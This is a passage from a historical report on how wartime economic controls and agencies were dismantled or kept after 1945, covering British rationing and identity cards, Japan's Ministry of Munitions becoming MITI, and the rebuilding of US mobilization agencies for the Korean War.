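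Irving's study of the government's files shows that the first announcement was much smaller than it sounded. Some of the controls had already gone. A week earlier, Wilson had given the Chancellor a figure more than 130,000 licences lower than the one he announced, and his first draft of the speech did not mention a total. The vacuum flask scheme accounted for most of the licences. The government expected to save only 30 or 40 jobs, and the head of the civil service worried that *The Economist* would notice. Merriam admitted that the bonfire "had a better press" than it deserved. The two bonfires and the end of clothes rationing together removed about 1,300 jobs, so the later steps cut more than the first.

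The timing was also convenient. Wilson hinted at the first bonfire on the last working day before a tribunal began investigating bribery over licences at his department. He announced the end of clothes rationing on the eve of a by-election caused by the resignation of a junior minister caught up in the scandal. Churchill's slogan for the scandal was "if you destroy a free market, you create a black one".

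Irving disagrees with those on Labour's left who thought Wilson was abandoning socialism. A 1950 pamphlet complained of an "epidemic of decontrol", but Wilson had an economic case, since quotas based on prewar output protected inefficient firms from competition. He also still wanted to keep what he called basic controls. The left had reason to worry about the direction of policy, but little reason to blame Wilson for the end of vacuum flask licences.

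### The permanent bill and the Conservative removals

Labour's clearest attempt to make emergency powers permanent came in October 1950, when the government promised a bill to keep its main economic powers. The bill would have let ministers regulate production, distribution, consumption and prices, with some safeguards for Parliament, but they never introduced it.

Labour had a majority of only five after the February 1950 election, so a controversial bill would have been hard to pass. Rearmament for the Korean War also gave ministers a reason to rely on the powers they already had. It was not obvious which powers they should make permanent. The party's research department had recognized in 1948 that many controls would be unnecessary by the early 1950s, and in May 1950 Wilson criticized the existing system in a memorandum and proposed working with selected leading companies instead. The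 1945 act's five-year term ended that December, and Parliament then renewed it a year at a time, as Davies had wanted at the start.

The Conservatives won the election of October 1951 after years of promising to "set the people free". They removed controls steadily but took almost three years to end food rationing.

| Control | Ended |
|---|---|
| Bread rationing | July 1948 |
| Clothes rationing | March 1949 |
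| Petrol rationing | May 1950 |
| Tea rationing | October 1952 |
| Sweet rationing | February 1953 |
| Sugar rationing | September 1953 |
| Butter, margarine and cheese rationing | May 1954 |
| Meat and bacon rationing | July 1954 |
| Household coal rationing | 1958 |

The Ministry of Food merged with the Ministry of Agriculture nine months after meat rationing ended. This roughly matched Anderson's 1945 plan to keep the ministry for as long as the government controlled food. It suggests that an agency can last ten years after a war without trying to hold on to power, if the shortage it manages lasts nearly as long.

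### The identity card case

Identity cards lasted for different reasons. Parliament introduced them in September 1939, through the National Registration Act, to help mobilize the population. The act was to remain in force until the government declared, by Order in Council, that the emergency that had led to it was over, so ending it required a minister to act. The equivalent First World War law had applied only "during the continuance of the present war" and ended automatically in 1921.

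On 7 December 1950 a policeman, Harold Muckle, stopped Clarence Willcock in his car in north London and asked for his identity card. Willcock, who managed a dry-cleaning firm, refused. The Liberal Democrat History Group's *Harry Willcock* (2014) quotes him as saying, "I am a Liberal, and I am against this sort of thing." Muckle gave him a form ordering him to show the card at a police station within 48 hours. According to The Independent, Willcock threw the form on the pavement.

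The magistrates convicted Willcock but gave him an absolute discharge, which meant no punishment. He appealed, arguing that the emergency had ended. A court of seven judges ruled against him in June 1951. According to the case summary *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle*, they reasoned that the war was over but the act was still law because the government had not made the Order in Council needed to end it.

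The judges made clear that they disliked this result. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, approved of the discharge and said that routine demands for cards were "wholly unreasonable". He said that Parliament had passed the act for security, and that using wartime laws for other purposes tended to turn law-abiding people into lawbreakers. Another judge, Patrick Devlin, warned against letting the public think that the emergency had become "a sort of statutory fiction".

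The Metropolitan Police then told officers to demand cards only when absolutely necessary, such as when they suspected a serious crime (Hansard, 1951). But the government kept the act. On 2 July Attlee told Davies only that ministers were keeping emergency laws "under review" (Hansard, 1951).

The Marquess of Reading attacked the cards in the House of Lords later that month (Hansard, 1951). In October 1950 the government had used an identical ending clause to end another 1939 act, on debts and the courts. Reading found it absurd that the same emergency was over for one act but not for the other.

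The government defended the cards by listing their uses in military service, food rationing, the National Health Service, family allowances and withdrawals from the Post Office Savings Bank. Some of these services had not existed in their current form when Parliament approved the cards. Reading replied that rationing had worked without identity cards in the First World War, and that a friend of his had recently obtained a new card just by giving a name and address. He also asked whether any government would have dared to introduce identity cards in 1946 to run the health service.

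That question is a good test of whether an emergency power has outlived its purpose. The cards were probably useful to clerks, and abolishing them would have caused some inconvenience, but ministers had never had to persuade Parliament that this justified making everyone carry one in peacetime. Each new use also gave another department a reason to oppose abolition.

The Conservatives were not ready to abolish identity cards when they took office, but did so on 21 February 1952. The Minister of Health, Harry Crookshank, estimated that this would save £500,000 and about 1,500 staff (Hansard, 1952). The health service kept using the identity numbers to track patients after the cards had gone, because giving everybody a new number would have cost money. Doctors still had to ask temporary patients for their numbers (Hansard, *Patients (Identity Numbers)*).

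### The last emergency laws

The Conservatives kept renewing the 1945 act every year while they removed the controls that depended on it. Parliament repealed it in 1959 through the Emergency Laws (Repeal) Act, which also ended most of the remaining Defence Regulations. The 1959 act kept a few regulations for longer, and in 1964 Parliament made some of those permanent. One let the Treasury block payments to foreigners who were harming the British economy. Ministers used this power in April 1982 to freeze Argentine assets after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands.

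Exchange control lasted the longest of the major wartime controls. Under regulations made in 1939, people living in Britain needed permission to buy foreign currency or send money abroad. In 1945 Labour considered putting these regulations into the Supplies and Services Bill, as the Cabinet Emergency Legislation Committee's paper *Supplies and Services (Transitional Powers) Bill* (1945) shows. Parliament instead passed a separate Exchange Control Act in 1947, with no expiry date.

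Governments of both parties kept exchange control because they were trying to hold the pound at a fixed rate against the dollar and repeatedly ran short of reserves. In 1966 a Labour government limited British tourists to £50 a year for travel outside the countries that used sterling. Exchange control also met less resistance than food rationing, probably because most people seldom needed foreign money, and no minister had to defend the controls in an annual debate.

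The pound began to float in 1972, which weakened the case for the controls, but Britain kept them for another seven years. Margaret Thatcher's government removed the last of them in October 1979, when North Sea oil was strengthening the pound. The act remained law until 1987.

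## Japan's Ministry of Munitions becomes a trade ministry, 1943 to 1952

Most officials in Japan's Ministry of Munitions kept their jobs, even though Japan lost the war and then spent almost seven years under foreign occupation. On 26 August 1945, eleven days after the emperor announced the surrender, the cabinet turned the ministry back into the Ministry of Commerce and Industry. In 1949 that became the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which directed industrial policy during Japan's postwar boom.

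### How the ministry began

Before 1943 the army and navy each supervised their own suppliers. By July 1940 the army controlled 359 private factories, and by May 1941 the navy controlled 309, according to the Osaka University paper *The Wartime Planned Economy and Private Sector* (2010). About 200 factories were under both services. The government hoped that a single ministry could increase the factories' output, especially of aircraft.

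On 1 November 1943 Japan formed the Ministry of Munitions from most of the Ministry of Commerce and Industry and the Cabinet Planning Board, which had drawn up the wartime plans for allocating materials. Prime Minister Hideki Tojo made himself minister, and Nobusuke Kishi, until then the commerce minister, became his deputy.

The new ministry took charge of metals, fuel and machinery, and gained the electricity bureau of the communications ministry. Commerce and Industry's price control and textile work went to a Ministry of Agriculture and Commerce, and its foreign trade work went to the Ministry of Greater East Asia, according to the lists in *Search by Organization Chart* from JACAR, Japan's official archive for modern Asian history. Several hundred existing officials received the new title of "munitions officer", according to JACAR's *Munitions Officer*.

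In 1944, the ministry's only full calendar year, machinery output rose by 16 percent while textile output nearly halved, according to an index reprinted in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* by the political scientist Chalmers Johnson (1982). Iron and steel output fell by 7 percent, so the ministry was shifting a shrinking supply of resources towards weapons.

### The change of name in August 1945

The cabinet formed on 17 August 1945 put Chikuhei Nakajima, the founder of a large aircraft company, in charge of the Ministry of Munitions. On 26 August, two days before the first American occupation troops landed, the cabinet abolished the ministry, transferred its work to a revived Ministry of Commerce and Industry and kept Nakajima as minister.

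The reference article *Ministry of International Trade and Industry* attributes the change to an attempt "to avoid scrutiny from the Americans". This is plausible, since officials had reason to prefer that an occupying army find them working on commerce rather than munitions. But JACAR shows that on the same day the cabinet undid much of the 1943 arrangement, breaking up the Ministry of Agriculture and Commerce, and also abolished the Ministry of Greater East Asia. Japan no longer needed a ministry to order weapons, so fear of the Americans probably explains the speed of the change better than the change itself.

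| Work | From November 1943 | After August 1945 | From May 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy industry | Munitions | Commerce and Industry | MITI |
| Textiles | Agriculture and Commerce | Commerce and Industry, except silk | MITI |
| Foreign trade | Greater East Asia | Board of Trade | MITI |
| Economic planning | Munitions | Economic Stabilization Board, from 1946 | Economic Stabilization Board |

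MITI had wider responsibilities than the Ministry of Munitions. John Dower notes in *The Useful War* (1995) that MITI combined authority over industry and trade to a degree that even the wartime militarists had not achieved.

By contrast, the government abolished the army and navy ministries on 30 November 1945. It replaced them with two demobilization ministries, whose job was to bring the forces home and discharge them, leaving no army or navy to administer.

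### Who lost their jobs

On 4 January 1946 the occupation authorities ordered the Japanese government to remove seven categories of people from public office. One category was career army and navy personnel, according to the National Diet Library's *Purge of Undesirables from Public Office*, but none was specifically for economic officials.

The purge removed 42 officials of the Munitions Ministry and nine of the Finance Ministry, according to a chapter by the economist Richard Werner, posted online as *werner 3* (2019). Johnson writes that the purge touched this part of the bureaucracy "hardly at all". That may be a slight overstatement, because if most of the 42 were among the several hundred munitions officers, the ministry lost perhaps a tenth of those officers. But it clearly kept enough people to carry on. The purge also removed few people from private companies, fewer than 1,600 across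 about 400 firms.

From the end of the war until 1976, every vice-minister, the ministry's top career official, had experience of the munitions years. The first of them, Etsusaburo Shiina, had joined in 1923. Kishi spent three years in prison as a suspected war criminal but never stood trial, and he became prime minister in 1957.

### Why the occupation needed them

General Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP), governed through the Japanese bureaucracy. Werner contrasts this with the more direct rule in occupied Germany. Under his instructions of November 1945, MacArthur was not to take responsibility for rebuilding the economy, but he still had to govern a hungry country. Industrial output in 1946 was about a fifth of its 1944 level. Ministry officials knew which mines were working and who needed the coal, and SCAP's staff would have struggled to replace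 that knowledge quickly.

The occupation also weakened the officials' rivals. It dissolved the army and navy, which had competed with civilian ministries for control of industry. It removed hundreds of officials of the Home Ministry, which had run the police, and broke up the holding companies through which a few families had controlled much of big business.

The officials even gained some power they had shared with companies during the war. The wartime government had run many of its controls through "control associations", one for each industry and often led by company executives. SCAP ordered these disbanded in mid-1946, but many regrouped at once. *The Good Occupation?* (Yoshiro Miwa and Ramseyer 2009) describes how the coal association dissolved itself in May 1946, ahead of the order, and reappeared the next day as the Coal Mining Association.

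At first a new law on scarce materials let democratically organized trade associations allocate goods. SCAP then called for government corporations to distribute goods where ordinary trade could not. SCAP's *Methods of Control under the Temporary Demand and Supply Adjustments Act* barred the corporations' staff from owning shares in the companies they supplied. In 1947 the Japanese government deleted the law's article on trade associations. SCAP had a good reason to object to companies rationing their own competitors, but as a result officials made more of the decisions.

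### A temporary law with five more years

The government's wartime powers over materials had rested largely on the National General Mobilization Law of 1938, which Japan repealed after the surrender. Officials gained a new legal basis for these powers on 1 October 1946, in the Japanese government's *Temporary Demand and Supply Adjustment Bill* (1946). It let ministers allocate goods and, when goods were extremely scarce, forbid particular uses of them or order companies to produce them. The maximum penalty for disobeying was ten years in prison with hard labour, compared with one year in prison under the American Second War Powers Act.

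The law was due to expire on 1 April 1948, or earlier if the government abolished the Economic Stabilization Board, the planning body whose policies ministers had to follow. The second condition sensibly ensured that the powers did not outlast the body supervising them, but it also gave any minister who wanted to continue allocating steel a reason to keep the Board.

The Diet, Japan's parliament, kept extending the Temporary Demand and Supply Adjustment Law, sometimes the day before it was due to expire. On 31 March 1949 the Japanese government moved the expiry date to 1 April 1950. On 31 March 1951 the *Law for Partial Amendments to the Temporary Demand and Supply Adjustment Law* (1951) extended it for another year, but limited its powers to goods in "extraordinary short supply".

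A year later, the government replaced the law with the *Law concerning Temporary Measures for Adjustment of Demand and Supply* (1952). Ministers could now allocate only nickel, cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum and platinum, although they could still restrict the use of other scarce materials. A company that objected to an order could have a public hearing. The new law also had an expiry date, 1 April 1953. The repeated deadlines did not end the power quickly, but the Diet narrowed it as shortages eased.

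### The Economic Stabilization Board

The Economic Stabilization Board was initially set up for one year in August 1946. The *Economic Stabilization Board Order* (1946) made the prime minister its president and let him give orders to other ministers on its behalf. The Board took its secretaries from the existing ministries. Dower calls it the successor to the wartime Planning Board, and Shin'ichi Tanaka, a former Planning Board official, thought its work was based on wartime planning.

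American civilians in SCAP's economic section, many of them admirers of Roosevelt's New Deal, had pushed the Japanese government to create the Board, and they wanted it to last. In March 1947 MacArthur wrote to Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida demanding firm control of wages and prices through the Board, though Yoshida had long opposed such controls.

Shigeto Tsuru, a Marxist economist, later recalled that he had drafted MacArthur's letter himself. By his account, the section's chief, who disliked strong controls, was away ill that day, and the chief's stand-in invited Tsuru to write whatever letter he wanted, then took it to MacArthur to sign. In May the government extended the Board's life and strengthened it, and Tsuru became its deputy chairman, a post SCAP's staff had created for him. If Tsuru's memory is right, the episode shows how people on both sides who favoured controls could use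 the occupation's authority to get round their own superiors.

A 1949 law re-established the Economic Stabilization Board, again as a temporary body. In 1952, the year the occupation ended, the government turned it into a planning and research agency without the Board's earlier emphasis on control, according to JACAR's *Records of the Economic Stabilization Board*. The agency became the Economic Planning Agency in 1955.

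### Coal for steel, steel for coal

The largest peacetime test of the controls was the "priority production" programme, which began around the start of 1947. Steel mills were short of coal and coal mines were short of steel. Officials gave the mills extra fuel, sent the resulting steel to the mines and used the additional coal to make more steel. Once both industries had recovered, they could supply everyone else.

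Miwa and Ramseyer think the programme failed. The government held the price of coal below the mines' reported costs and promised to make up the difference. For April to early July 1947, the mining companies claimed losses of 3.94 billion yen. The government covered 82.5 percent of this, but paid more than two-thirds of its share only in late March 1948, after inflation had reduced its value. In the meantime, it lent the companies money, which they could use for other things. The price rules also gave the best mines little reason to improve, and their productivity stagnated while weaker mines became more productive.

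Manufacturers with official coupons often couldn't find a seller. In early 1948 steel buyers had outstanding orders for 308,000 tons, but suppliers were willing to fill only 120,000. Bicycle makers bought 45 percent of their coke on the black market. In the 1947 fiscal year, output reached 86 percent of the plan for steel, 73 percent for pig iron and 67 percent for cement.

Coal output still grew, despite the missed target. It was a little over 2 million tons a month for most of 1947, reached the target of 2.5 million in December and rose as high as 2.9 million in 1948, while most of the controls were still in force. Miwa and Ramseyer point out that this growth came mainly from hiring more miners, since output per miner barely changed. But one purpose of a priority programme was to draw workers into the mines.

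Yoshida returned to power in October 1948 and began to remove the controls. Coal output rose to 3 million tons a month when he decontrolled the lowest grade, and to 3.5 million in March 1949. This rise is Miwa and Ramseyer's best evidence, but their later figures support their case less well. Yoshida had decontrolled the whole industry by July 1950, yet output was 38 million tons that year, or about 3.2 million a month, and 42 million in 1955, or 3.5 million a month. Decontrol may have allowed a quick increase, but it did not produce a lasting boom in coal.

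Miwa and Ramseyer credit decontrol with ending inflation, but black-market inflation had almost stopped by July 1948, three months before Yoshida took over. By then his predecessor had removed only some of the controls. In *Postwar Recovery 1945–49*, Kenichi Ohno blames the inflation on the government creating money to cover its deficits. He says inflation stayed in triple digits until 1949, so he is probably using different prices from Miwa and Ramseyer.

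### Foreign currency

As officials' power to allocate coal and steel shrank, they gained a more useful power over foreign currency. Under a law of December 1949, exporters had to sell the foreign currency they earned to the government, which decided in a regular budget how much to release for each kind of import. Some form of this budget had existed since 1937, and it lasted until 1964.

Suppose officials have $100,000 left in the budget for machinery, and a textile company and a steel company each want an American machine at that price. The textile company may have plenty of yen and be willing to pay more, but it can't legally get the dollars if MITI prefers steel. Japan imported most of its raw materials and much of its advanced machinery, so officials could influence a company's growth without telling it what to make. Johnson writes that in the years of fast growth, controlling this budget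 "meant control of the entire economy".

As in Britain, a real shortage of dollars made exchange control easy to defend, and the law had no expiry date. Exchange control was MITI's strongest peacetime tool, but MITI did not simply inherit it from the Ministry of Munitions, which had never held this power because foreign trade had gone to another ministry in 1943.

### Johnson, Noguchi and their critics

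Johnson called Japan a "developmental state", meaning one that sets goals for the economy, such as which industries the country should have, and steers companies towards them. He contrasted it with the United States, where the government mostly regulates how companies compete. On his account, MITI's officials learned during the 1930s and 1940s how to set such goals and steer companies. He quoted the scholar Yasuyuki Maeda, who thought the wartime attempt to build heavy industry had left officials with policy tools and the knowledge of how to use them.

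Johnson thought the ministry gained many of its powers by accident, in fights with other ministries that it "sometimes 'won' by losing". He described the wartime controls as disastrous, and thought officials got much better results after the war, when they persuaded companies with cheap loans, tax breaks and import permits instead of trying to command them.

The economist Yukio Noguchi, who joined the Finance Ministry in 1964, argues more broadly that wartime reforms from around 1940 shaped the whole postwar economy, including its banks, taxes and companies. Noguchi (1998) gave this idea its name in *The 1940 system*. According to the publisher's summary of his *Economic History of Japan after the Pacific War*, he says Japan retains this system in its economic thinking and policy.

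According to figures from Noguchi and Eisuke Sakakibara, cited by Dower, industry raised about nine yen from shareholders for every yen from banks in 1931. By 1945 the ratio had reversed, and it was about the same in the 1960s. But postwar companies might have relied on banks anyway, since few families had savings to put into shares. The number of banks is better evidence of a lasting wartime change, because mergers cut it from 418 in 1936 to 61 by the end of the war, and it hardly changed afterwards.

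The economic historian Tetsuji Okazaki accepts that wartime reforms weakened shareholders and tied companies more closely to banks. But he notes that by the end of the war the government had to allow company profits and leave more decisions to the factories, so central direction was only part of what peacetime Japan inherited. Scholars who emphasize postwar reforms add that the occupation legalized unions and gave land to tenant farmers. Johnson agreed that such reforms had modernized business, though he thought they left the state's leading role intact.

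Other critics doubt that MITI mattered much to growth. Johnson quotes the economist Hugh Patrick, who gave most of the credit to private companies in fairly free markets but admitted that standard measures left more than 40 percent of output growth unexplained. Johnson conceded that Sony and Honda had succeeded without strong government ties, and that he couldn't prove any particular industry would have failed without the ministry.

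The two sides disagree about whether the officials helped the economy, but they largely agree that the officials kept their power, at least in the 1940s. In a 2004 paper, Miwa and Ramseyer write that the early postwar government "merely continued" its wartime controls. This is close to Johnson's view of how the officials survived, although Miwa and Ramseyer think the results were terrible.

The ministry could adopt a new purpose because its officials' main skill was useful to almost any government. Officials who could work out how much coal a steel mill needed to make aircraft parts could do the same for railway track. The ministry's change of name probably helped them through the first few weeks, but they kept their jobs because MacArthur needed them. If the Americans had ruled Japan directly or had wanted a free market from the start, the new name would have protected them much less.

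## Rebuilding economic mobilization for the Korean War, 1947 to 1953

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, three years after the Office of Temporary Controls closed. By then the American government had given up nearly all the powers and offices it had used to direct the Second World War economy, and it rebuilt most of them within about a year. People who want to keep an emergency agency often argue that the country might need it again. The Korean War gives a rough idea of what a government loses when it closes such agencies and has to rebuild them.

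### What was left in June 1950

Congress created the National Security Resources Board in July 1947 to plan economic mobilization for war. The Board consisted of a chairman and seven cabinet secretaries, and it could advise the president but not give orders to departments or factories. Bell, in *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, judges it ineffective, partly because the secretaries could bypass the chairman and go directly to the president. In May 1950 Truman told his cabinet that he would transfer the Board's functions to its chairman, with the secretaries as his advisers, according to a note held by the Truman Library (1950).

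The chairman was Stuart Symington, who had run the surplus property programme in 1945. According to Time's *Blueprints for War*, his staff of 250 had a draft bill of 20 emergency powers ready for Congress. The government had also placed "phantom orders" for $900 million of machine tools. These were complete contracts that manufacturers kept in their safes until a telegram from Washington activated them.

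The government still had some factories in reserve, a stockpile of 75 materials worth $1.6 billion and an Industrial Mobilization Plan from 1947. In a 1983 history of American mobilization, Vawter calls the plan "a detailed plan for a plan", and officials were working on only 22 of its 70 intended annexes. But they had begun surveying factories to find out what each could make in a war.

### The Defense Production Act

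Truman asked Congress for new powers on 19 July and signed the *Defense Production Act of 1950* on 8 September, less than eleven weeks after the invasion. Much of the act repeated what the government had done in the Second World War.

| Title | What it allowed | Wartime precedent |
|---|---|---|
| I. Priorities and allocations | Rank orders, divide up materials and factory space, ban hoarding | Second War Powers Act, with the same maximum penalty |
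| II. Requisition | Take equipment, materials or plants for defence, with compensation | Wartime requisitioning |
| III. Expansion of supply | Make and guarantee loans, buy minerals, put government equipment in private plants | Defense Plant Corporation and other government lenders |
| IV. Prices and wages | Set price ceilings and control wages | Price control and stabilization acts of 1942 |
| V. Labour disputes | Call voluntary conferences and carry out what they agreed | National War Labor Board |
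| VI. Credit | Limit instalment buying and loans for new building | An order of August 1941 for instalment buying; the building controls were largely new |
| VII. General provisions | Create agencies, employ unpaid executives, exempt approved agreements from antitrust law | The dollar-a-year men and wartime antitrust exemptions |

Congress gave Truman less power than Symington's staff had proposed in their draft bill, which also provided for job controls, censorship and new government corporations. The act ruled out new corporations and exempted rents, professional fees, newspapers, insurance and utilities from price control. It also barred price ceilings on farm products below a set minimum.

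Under Title IV, if the president put a ceiling on the price of a product, he also had to control wages in the industry that made it. If his ceilings came to cover a large part of retail trade, he had to control prices and wages generally, through a new independent agency. People who objected to a price order could appeal to the Emergency Court of Appeals, the special court for wartime price cases. Congress had never abolished the court, and the act continued it.

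Congress also set the act to expire in stages, with Titles IV, V and VI ending on 30 June 1951 and the rest a year later. In that last year, officials could use the remaining powers only for defence contracts already signed. Either the president or Congress could end the whole act sooner. Any agency created under the act could stay open for up to six months after its authority expired, to wind up its affairs. Truman had set no such limit when he created the Civilian Production Administration in 1945.

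### New offices for old jobs

Truman first gave most of the powers to existing departments. The Commerce Department, which in 1947 had been the last to hold the War Production Board's powers, took charge of steel, lumber, chemicals and most other industrial materials. Truman had ruled out full mobilization, according to War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake*, although Symington's Board, created for such a crisis, was urging it.

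China entered the war in late November, and on 16 December Truman declared a national emergency. He bypassed Symington's Board and set up an Office of Defense Mobilization with authority to direct the other agencies. He chose Charles E. Wilson to run it. Wilson had resigned from the War Production Board in 1944 after his quarrel with Nelson's staff.

| New body | Began | Job | Closest predecessor |
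|---|---|---|---|
| National Production Authority (in the Commerce Department) | September 1950 | Run priorities and allocations | War Production Board |
| Economic Stabilization Agency | September 1950 | Supervise price and wage policy | Office of Economic Stabilization |
| Wage Stabilization Board | September 1950 | Recommend wage controls | National War Labor Board and the wage board of 1946 |
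| Office of Defense Mobilization | December 1950 | Direct all the mobilization agencies | Office of War Mobilization |
| Defense Production Administration | January 1951 | Coordinate production programmes | War Production Board |
| Office of Price Stabilization | January 1951 | Set price ceilings | Office of Price Administration |

Some of the old law was also still usable. In August 1951, Truman created an agency to buy scarce minerals, relying partly on the contracting powers in the First War Powers Act of 1941 (Truman, 1951, *Executive Order 10281*).

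The new agencies had to do more than supply the troops in Korea. In April 1950 a secret report, NSC-68, had warned that by 1954 the Soviet Union might be able to launch a decisive atomic attack. Wilson's office therefore wanted enough spare capacity for a full-scale war, including plants able to build 50,000 aircraft and 35,000 tanks a year. It also wanted to expand the economy so that civilian factories could keep working, unlike in 1942.

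### How long it took

The Korean War agencies look much faster than their Second World War predecessors if the earlier mobilization began in May 1940, when Germany attacked France and Roosevelt set up his defence commission. They compare less well if it began with Pearl Harbor. The figures below are months from each starting point.

| Step | After May 1940 | After Pearl Harbor | After the invasion of South Korea |
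|---|---|---|---|
| Price control law | 21 (January 1942) | 2 | 2 (September 1950) |
| General price freeze | 24 (April 1942) | 5 | 7 (January 1951) |
| Office directing all the agencies | 37 (May 1943) | 18 | 6 (December 1950) |
| Controlled Materials Plan begins | 35 (April 1943) | 16 | 12 (July 1951) |

Neither 1940 nor Pearl Harbor is quite a fair starting point for the comparison. In 1940 the country was at peace and many voters wanted to stay out of the war, but by Pearl Harbor officials had already spent 18 months building agencies. The Korean War planners gained most on the jobs that had needed trial and error in the Second World War, such as designing the Controlled Materials Plan.

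Even so, planners first tried to do without the stricter plan. Dorn (2024), in *Red gold*, a study of copper supply, finds that milder controls quickly proved inadequate and all but forced planners to return to it. They initially applied the plan only to defence suppliers and left civilian manufacturers to compete for the remaining metal. The civilian companies could not get enough, so Wilson extended the plan to them.

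Weapons production took longer to build up than the mobilization offices did. Factories spent most of 1951 tooling up, and the engineers and draftsmen they needed were often in the wrong places. By July 1952 the factories were making more than 800 military aircraft a month, over three times the 1950 rate.

### The price rise before the freeze

Prices rose fastest before the government took effective action to control them. By the end of September 1950, prices for a group of 28 basic commodities had risen 25 percent, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Price Stabilization*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index rose 6.7 percent between June 1950 and January 1951.

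Military spending cannot directly explain much of the rise in prices, since defence still took only about 7 percent of national output in December. Shoppers who remembered the last war were stocking up, and sellers were raising prices before anyone could stop them. In December officials issued voluntary standards and warned that any later ceilings would return prices to their 1 December levels. Kaufmann, a former economist at the Economic Stabilization Agency, recounts in *The Problem of Coordinating Price and Wage Programs in 1950-1953* that so many prices had risen by the end of January that officials gave up the plan to return to 1 December prices.

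The freeze of 26 January 1951 capped most prices at the highest level each seller had charged since 19 December, according to an editors' note to Truman (1951). A shop that had raised its coats from $20 to $23 early in January could go on charging $23, while a competitor that had obeyed the voluntary standards might be limited to $20. Sellers who expected ceilings therefore had a reason to raise prices beforehand, whereas in 1946 they had held goods back because they expected ceilings to end.

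Price ceilings were delayed mainly because Truman chose to try other measures first. He had held the legal power to impose ceilings since September but had hoped that credit controls and voluntary restraint would be enough. That winter his stabilization officials told reporters they were planning for ceilings but saw no need for them yet. The closing of the old price office was also partly to blame. *The Korean War* (2009) quotes Truman as saying on 15 January that officials were opening price and wage offices as fast as they could find people to staff them. A small permanent staff might have saved a few weeks, but it would not have made Truman decide sooner.

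The revived controls were also milder. Under its main earnings test, the new price office expected an industry to absorb higher costs as long as its profits stayed above 85 percent of their average in its best three years from 1946 to 1949. Manufacturers earned about 23 percent on their net worth before tax in those years, compared with 9.9 percent in 1936 to 1939, the base period the wartime office had used.

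In July 1951 Congress weakened the controls further with an amendment by Senator Homer Capehart that let businesses pass on more of their higher costs. Truman had vetoed a bill with a similar provision from Senator Taft in 1946, but he signed this one.

The government had even more trouble getting consent to wage controls. Neither the union nor the business members of the Wage Stabilization Board would vote for the wage freeze, so Eric Johnston, the head of the Economic Stabilization Agency, issued it himself. In February the union members walked out. The immediate dispute was over whether wages could rise 10 or 12 percent above their January 1950 level, but they also resented having two layers of officials between them and the president. Truman later gave unions more seats, and they came back.

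### What the dismantling had cost

Vawter reports an estimate that spending $10 million a year to maintain reserve plants in the five years before the war would have saved $200 million to $300 million in repairs. By that estimate, the government saved $50 million on maintenance and later spent at least four times as much on repairs. The loss was small compared with the $52 billion that Congress made available for military and related purposes in the 1951 fiscal year.

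The loss of toolmakers mattered more. After 1945 the government sold its surplus machine tools for about 15 cents on the dollar, and 34 toolmaking companies closed for lack of business. By 1951 the industry apparently had a third of the capacity it had at the start of the Second World War, and that summer its backlog of orders reached 22 months.

Most of the old tools could not make parts for jet engines or guided missiles, so keeping them would not have solved this. It would have helped if more toolmakers had stayed in business. Those that survived were wary of expanding, so the government ordered 87,000 tools worth about $1.2 billion and promised to take any that private buyers did not want. By June 1958, industry had bought all but 400 of them.

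In January 1953 a government advisory committee under Harold Vance, a former president of the carmaker Studebaker, warned against letting war plants decay for a third time. It estimated that spending $500 million in advance on slow-to-build equipment for aircraft factories would add about $18 billion of production in the first two years of a war. The estimate was probably optimistic, since it assumed the next war would need those aircraft. Congress voted $250 million for reserve tools the following year, but the armed services spent none of it.

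The evidence supports maintaining equipment more strongly than keeping an agency open. Congress and the president could restore laws and offices within months once they agreed to, but a bankrupt toolmaker was much harder to replace. An agency with no shortage to manage would also have spent those five years looking for work, as the Civilian Production Administration had begun to do with veterans' housing.

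### The steel seizure

In March 1952 the Wage Stabilization Board recommended a raise of 26 cents an hour for steelworkers. The companies said they could not pay it without raising the price of steel by $12 a ton, well above the increase the price rules allowed. Wilson thought the raise was too generous and resigned after disagreeing with Truman.

The union called a strike for April. Truman feared it would cut off weapons production, and on 8 April he ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills. Roosevelt had also seized plants threatened by strikes, but from 1943 a statute expressly allowed this. That statute had expired, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to give presidents a similar power in labour disputes. Truman relied instead on his general authority as president and commander in chief.

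The steel companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to give such an order had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that this order had no basis in either. The Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but the government admitted that it had not met the act's conditions. The dissenters thought the president could keep steel flowing to an army at war until Congress decided what to do. Truman had told Congress that it could overrule him, and Congress had neither approved the seizure nor stopped it.

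The Court left the president's powers under the act untouched. It held only that he could not use an emergency to take a power that Congress had withheld. A court may therefore stop an agency founded by executive order from doing things no law allows, even in wartime. This check works only if someone has grounds to sue and the president obeys, and here both conditions were met within eight weeks.

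Truman returned the mills, and the workers then went on strike for 53 days. The settlement raised wages and benefits by 21.5 cents an hour and let the companies raise steel prices by $5.20 a ton. Truman's economic advisers estimated that the strike prevented the production of about 20 million tons of steel and 520,000 cars, though Bell writes that it did less damage than officials had feared.

### Decontrol in 1953

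Dwight Eisenhower had campaigned against direct controls, and in February 1953, soon after taking office, he began to remove them. He ended all wage controls and lifted price ceilings on meat, furniture, restaurant meals and most department-store goods, but kept those on drugs, bread and milk for the moment. Time's *The New Freedom* reported that 1,700 wage officials were losing their jobs and that another 6,000 posts would eventually be cut.

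Congress let parts of the Defense Production Act expire in 1953. Titles IV and V, which covered prices, wages and labour disputes, expired on 30 April, and Titles II and VI, which covered requisition and credit, expired on 30 June. The *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* renewed Titles I, III and VII on 30 June for two years, so the president kept the powers to rank defence orders, allocate materials and pay for new capacity.

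Congress narrowed the allocation power when renewing it. The president could now control the general distribution of a material to civilians only if the material was scarce and essential to defence, and if defence needs would otherwise cause real hardship in the civilian market. Congress also barred the price office from sharing unpublished information with any agency except the Justice Department, unless the president decided that defence required it.

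Price control ended almost three months before the armistice of 27 July 1953, but the priority powers continued after the armistice, so the end of the war does not explain which powers survived. Inflation had faded by the time price control ended, which removed its main justification, and it affected almost every business and shopper in the country. The consumer price index rose only about 1.5 percent in the year after February 1953, which suggests that the ceilings were doing little to hold down prices by the end.

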